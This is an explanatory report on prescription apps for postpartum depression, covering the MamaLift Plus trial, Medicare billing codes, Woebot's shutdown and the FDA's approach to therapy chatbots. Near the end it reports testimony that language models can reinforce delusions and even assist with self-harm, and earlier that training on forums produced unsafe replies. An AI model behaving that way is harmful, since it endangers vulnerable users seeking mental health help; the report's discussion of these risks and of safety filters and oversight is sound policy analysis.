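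Curio advertised a "paid research study" on social media and gave a $100 gift card to women who completed it. Of the 2,177 people it screened, 637 couldn't join because the trial was already full. Women in 33 states took part. A lack of interest in apps among mothers with PPD, or the three-month limit alone, therefore probably doesn't explain WB001's recruitment problems. The in-person visit and the four weeks of stable care are more likely causes, although Woebot Health may also have spent less on advertising or started at a bad time for the company.

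Paid online recruitment can attract impostors, as it did in the W-PPMA trial, which drew 580 fake accounts. In Curio's trial, a licensed mental health provider interviewed each woman to confirm the diagnosis, which was a useful safeguard. Women also had to score from 13 to 19 on the EPDS and answer "never" or "hardly ever" to its question about self-harm.

The FDA cleared MamaLift Plus as an addition to clinician-managed care, but no one tracked what care the women in the trial received under its looser rules. About 79 percent took no antidepressants. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the app works alongside any particular treatment.

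### A very large effect

After eight weeks, 82 of the 95 women given MamaLift Plus (86 percent) had improved by at least four points on the EPDS, compared with 11 of the 46 given the sham app (24 percent). Curio had expected rates of 60 and 40 percent. The sham app had a similar design and took about as much time, but contained no CBT. Eleven women gave no score after the start, and Curio counted them as not having improved. Even if all six of those in the sham group had improved, that group's rate would have been only 37 percent.

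On average, scores fell by 8.3 points with MamaLift Plus and 1.9 points with the sham. That difference is a Cohen's d of about 1.5, calculated from the standard deviations that Malladi reports. The W-PPMA trial found an effect of 0.16, and the full WB001 pivotal trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.4.

The small improvement in the sham group is as surprising as the large one in the treatment group. Women were selected for the trial because they had high scores, which tend to fall over eight weeks even without treatment. Malladi's paper also cites two trials of zuranolone, a pill for PPD, in which women on placebo improved about three-quarters as much as women on the drug. Women using the sham app improved less than a quarter as much as women using MamaLift Plus.

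One possible explanation is that women worked out which app they had. Curio called both apps the "SuMMER study app" and gave them the same look, but did not check whether participants could tell them apart. Women who suspected they had the sham might have been disappointed, and those who recognized real therapy might have expected to feel better. Because women rated their own depression, such expectations could have affected the main result directly.

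The clinicians' ratings are a weak check on this. Curio planned for a mental health provider to rate every woman on the 17-item Hamilton scale at the end, but only 43 of the 141 completed that assessment. The 33 women with MamaLift Plus improved by an average of 12.1 points and the ten with the sham by 9.4, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The effect size was about 0.4, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.1. On this scale, the sham group improved 78 percent as much as the treatment group, much like the placebo groups in the zuranolone trials.

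The 43 women may not be typical, since most participants left before being assessed, and ten women are too few for a reliable average. Still, these ratings fit a moderate benefit better than the very large one that the women's own scores suggest. If Woebot Health had finished its trial, a clinician who did not know which app each woman had would have assessed the main outcome. That would have been a stronger test, although expectations would still have had an effect, because clinicians rely on what patients say.

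Curio acknowledges several of these problems in its summary for the FDA, including the missing check on blinding and the failure to track usual care. It also notes that the trial protocol did not specify how to handle missing data, and that it made no statistical correction for stopping the trial early. Because the difference is so large, these last two problems probably would not change the conclusion that women given MamaLift Plus reported more improvement.

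The trial did not follow women beyond eight weeks, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted. It also recorded few harms, partly because staff did not ask women about them. Staff found four adverse events by looking for worrying words in what women typed and for EPDS scores that had risen by four points or more. When the software detected such words, it alerted staff, who contacted the woman's clinician. Woebot's general app left users to call for help themselves.

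Curio paid for the study, and all the authors worked for the company and held shares or options in it. Malladi reports that the analysts did not know which group was which, and that only one author helped run the trial, as a research coordinator. The best way to find out how well MamaLift Plus works would be a trial by an independent team, with clinician ratings for nearly every participant.

### Who pays for prescription apps now

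Curio planned to launch MamaLift Plus in the summer of 2024, according to Open Minds' *FDA Approves Curio Digital Therapeutics PDT For Postpartum Depression* (2024). The *MamaLift Plus* entry in AccessGUDID, the US government's device database, listed the app as in commercial distribution in July 2025, which means that the company offered it for sale. The entry doesn't show how many women have used the app or whether their insurers paid for it.

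Medicare introduced three billing codes for digital mental health treatment devices in 2025. Noridian's *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments*, a guide from one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, explains what they cover:

- **G0552** pays for supplying the device and teaching the patient to use it, once per course of treatment.
- **G0553** pays for the first 20 minutes a month that a clinician spends managing the treatment.
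- **G0554** pays for each additional 20 minutes.

The device itself has no national price. Regional contractors set their own prices because the cost of these products varies so much, according to *New Reimbursement Opportunities for Digital Mental Health Treatment in 2025* (2024). A company therefore can't be sure that a code will bring in anything like the $1,345 that Pear averaged.

The codes also require a clinician's involvement. Their conditions include a mental health diagnosis and ongoing behavioral treatment under a plan of care (DLA Piper, 2025). This suits an app like MamaLift Plus, which the FDA cleared only as an addition to such care. The codes are much less helpful to women who want an app because they cannot find a therapist, the group Woebot Health focused on in its argument about access.

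At first, Medicare limited the codes to the FDA class that includes MamaLift Plus and Somryst. For 2026, it added devices for ADHD (CMS, *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026*). AMCP (2025), an organization for managed care pharmacists, welcomed the proposed change but objected that the codes still left out apps for diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic pain.

For postpartum depression, the codes have little direct effect because few new mothers have Medicare. They matter mainly as an example to private insurers, which often follow Medicare, and to state Medicaid programs, which were Pear's main source of revenue. McCann had wanted Congress to go further and create a separate benefit for prescription apps, above all in Medicaid, and a proposal for Medicare coverage was already circulating when Pear went bankrupt. A separate benefit would have addressed the question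 of which benefit category the apps belong in, but insurers would still have had reason to ask how well each one worked.

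## Why Woebot closed its app, and how the FDA treats therapy chatbots

After stopping the pivotal trial of WB001 in May 2023, Woebot Health kept its chatbot available for two more years in three versions that it could offer without the FDA's permission: Woebot for Adults, Woebot for Adolescents and Woebot for Maternal Health. The app was free to download, but according to its App Store listing, people needed an access code from a health care provider, an employer or another partner. Those organizations presumably paid Woebot Health.

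A notice in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved any of the three products. At a November 2025 meeting, Gioia Guerrieri of the FDA explained two reasons wellness software can avoid review, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Some mental health software is not a medical device, and some is a device with such low risk that the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. All other mental health software, including WB001, needs review before sale. Woebot's wellness apps could fit either of the unreviewed categories.

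Apart from citing an "internal company decision" in the trial registry, Woebot Health does not appear to have announced what became of WB001. In April 2025, it emailed users that it would retire the app on June 30. Users could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymize all account data after July 31 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025).

Woebot Health stayed in business after closing the app. Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that the company had nine staff working on a new product that would avoid the FDA. That July 2025 report seems to be the latest public news of the company.

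### Darcy's explanation

Alison Darcy, the founder, told Aguilar that the app shut down because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also pointed out that the agency had no guidance on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) summarizes her view that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

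People had written WB001's replies, and the FDA already had rules for such programs, so the missing guidance does not explain why the trial stopped. Pamela Scott of the FDA told the November 2025 meeting that existing regulations cover non-AI therapy software that patients use alongside their usual care. These regulations require software validation, a hazard analysis, suitable labeling and well-controlled clinical trials. Curio took this route with MamaLift Plus and won clearance less than a year after Woebot Health gave up its trial. WB001 used machine learning to sort what women typed, which might have raised extra questions, but the Breakthrough designation gave Woebot Health a way to settle them early.

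Cost better explains what happened to the trial. Woebot Health had planned for up to 25 sites, in-person visits and clinicians to rate depression, which are all expensive. Some of that expense came from the design, though, since Curio recruited 141 women online in five weeks. Woebot Health may have believed that the FDA would want the more demanding design, or the FDA may have asked for it. Neither has published their discussions.

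Woebot Health offered the app without FDA authorization, so the agency's requirements did not force the company to withdraw it, though they could have made the business harder to sustain. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers who cover digital treatments tend to favor prescription apps with FDA clearance, and that they did not yet cover standalone conversational tools. Without authorization, Woebot Health had to rely largely on employers and health systems. If it had rebuilt Woebot around a language model and claimed to treat depression, it would have needed a review for which the FDA had published no specific expectations. Darcy's explanation accounts better for why the company did not take that step than for why it closed the app.

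Lack of money is not an entirely separate explanation, since Darcy also cited cost. Other executives have made similar complaints. At the same meeting, the chief executive of Kintsugi, which developed software to detect depression from a person's voice, described long regulatory cycles and unclear routes to payment. The head of another small company, CooperSoft, asked for more efficient and predictable reviews. These executives know the costs firsthand, but they also stand to gain from lighter rules.

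Competition from general chatbots may also have mattered. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month the WB001 pivotal trial began. ChatGPT gave fluent answers to whatever users typed, while Woebot steered them through prewritten conversations. Andy Molnar, who has worked in digital health policy, told the FDA's advisers that unclear regulation and confusion with unregulated wellness apps had held back the whole digital therapeutics industry while millions of people turned to AI chatbots for emotional support. The case would be much stronger with figures showing that Woebot lost users to ChatGPT, but Woebot Health has not published any.

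### Why generated text is harder to review

With a scripted chatbot, a reviewer can read every reply before any patient does. The main remaining danger is that the software picks the wrong reply, for example by treating "I can't do this anymore" as a complaint about sleep. A language model writes each reply during the conversation and may answer the same message differently the next time. In a 2026 discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

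To be 95 percent confident that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply less than once in 10,000 messages, testers would need about 30,000 representative messages with no dangerous replies. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service with 10,000 users who each sent ten messages a day would produce about ten dangerous replies daily. Test results may also go out of date, because developers often build on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that another company may own and update. The FDA noted in its background paper for the November 2025 meeting that these models may not themselves be medical devices and that their makers intend them to change rapidly.

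Woebot Health tested filters as a way to limit the danger. Campellone and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative version of the chatbot (81 people) or a rules-based one (79) for two weeks. The generative version's filters checked what users typed for worrying language or a change of subject, and checked the model's output to stop it from giving medical advice or a diagnosis.

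The team found no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the software. They reviewed the generated statements afterward and judged that the filters had worked every time. The generative version accurately recognized and responded to users' feelings 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the rules-based version. Users' satisfaction and bond with the chatbot were similar in both groups.

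This is encouraging evidence that the filters worked under trial conditions, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harm. With no serious events among 81 people, the true rate over two weeks could still be as high as 3.6 percent. The study was also exploratory and by the developer, and two weeks is a short time to judge a depression treatment.

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth, has stronger evidence of benefit. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told the FDA's advisers that early versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then trained the model on conversations that experts wrote for it. In a randomized trial, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. But staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. The trial therefore tested Therabot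 only under human supervision, which a company with a million users would struggle to provide.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the FDA. On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot built on a language model. It would treat adults aged 22 and over with major depression who were not in therapy. Unlike WB001, the chatbot would be its users' only therapy.

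The panel thought such a product could bring therapy to more people sooner, especially in rural areas, but worried about invented or unsafe advice, missed signs of self-harm and overuse. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms. They also wanted the clinician to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They suggested a single-tap button for reaching help, which would be quicker than the hotline list in Woebot's general app.

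The panel favored trials that compare the software with a stronger control than a waiting list and measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. It also asked researchers to count the dangerous messages that the software missed. It advised starting tests under a clinician's supervision and reducing that supervision in steps. The abandoned WB001 trial would have followed the advice on comparison groups more closely than the W-PPMA trial did.

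The FDA then asked how the panel's answers would change if the company widened the product's use. The FDA minutes record much more caution:

| Proposed use | The panel's view |
| --- | --- |
| Without a prescription, for adults already diagnosed with depression | Only for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Much riskier; needs close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomized trials |
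| Diagnosing and treating several conditions without a clinician | The highest risk, with a very high bar for evidence |
| By prescription, for patients aged 21 or younger | Large pediatric trials and continuous oversight by a clinician |

### The FDA's policy in late 2026

The FDA had not authorized any medical device that uses generative AI by September 2026, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive. It had therefore authorized no generative therapy chatbots, though it had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use other forms of AI. It has given a few generative products the Breakthrough status that WB001 had. One, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, received it in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

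The FDA still has not written guidance for these products. On August 18, 2026, it issued a discussion paper on generative devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper raises the possibility of basing requirements on how much a device's output matters medically and how independently the device acts, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*. A chatbot that treats depression with no clinician involved would presumably rank high on both.

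The paper also proposes a "competency assessment", modeled loosely on the training of doctors. A developer would run the software through benchmark tests and then confirm the results with clinical evidence. For products built on another company's foundation model, the FDA suggests that the other company could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterward.

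*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not yet policy, and the FDA's page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on October 19, and Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In September, the FDA's device center listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

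An FDA pilot program lets some companies treat patients before their devices are authorized. Under the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency can agree not to enforce its premarket requirements when a company offers a device through ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Patients must be under a clinician's supervision, the device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and the FDA expects the company to apply for authorization later with the data it collects.

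MedTech Dive reported that the pilot had four participants by August 2026, two of them in mental health. One of these, Limbic, offers Unpacked, a service in which an AI voice agent delivers 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic scheduled the rollout to start on August 27, 2026.

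The TEMPO pilot should show how often patients drop out and may reveal problems. It is less suited to showing whether the therapy works. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a plan for analyzing outcomes, but its list of useful information does not include a control group. The pilot will also reach few women with postpartum depression because it runs through Medicare.

### Strict review and the chatbots that escape it

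Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued at the November 2025 meeting that any AI therapy tool needs rigorous clinical trials, and that the FDA had already cleared digital devices on limited evidence. He also warned that a company could use authorization to defend itself against patients seeking compensation for harm. Diana Zuckerman, head of the research group NCHR, opposed using the 510(k) route for these products and called for randomized trials. She argued that distinguishing wellness from treatment is unsafe because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

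William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin presented evidence to the panel that language models can reinforce delusions and even assist with self-harm. General chatbots, which use these models, mostly fall outside the FDA's oversight because their makers do not market them as treatments, and the panel's chair excluded them from the meeting's main subject. Still, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office.

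A developer who openly builds a chatbot for therapy therefore faces more scrutiny than one whose general-purpose product people use for therapy. Jacobson concluded that the FDA should support purpose-built systems and avoid rigid rules that limit them to one diagnosis or to prescription use. Slingshot AI, which sells a generative app called Ash as a wellness product, asked the panel not to recommend overly prescriptive new rules. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices.

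Dave's proposal deals more directly with the gap, because easier approval for therapy chatbots would leave general ones as they are. The proposal would also require the FDA to decide when an ordinary conversation about feelings becomes treatment. Easier approval could still help if it gave people a safer alternative, but the review would have to be strict enough to show that the alternative was safer.
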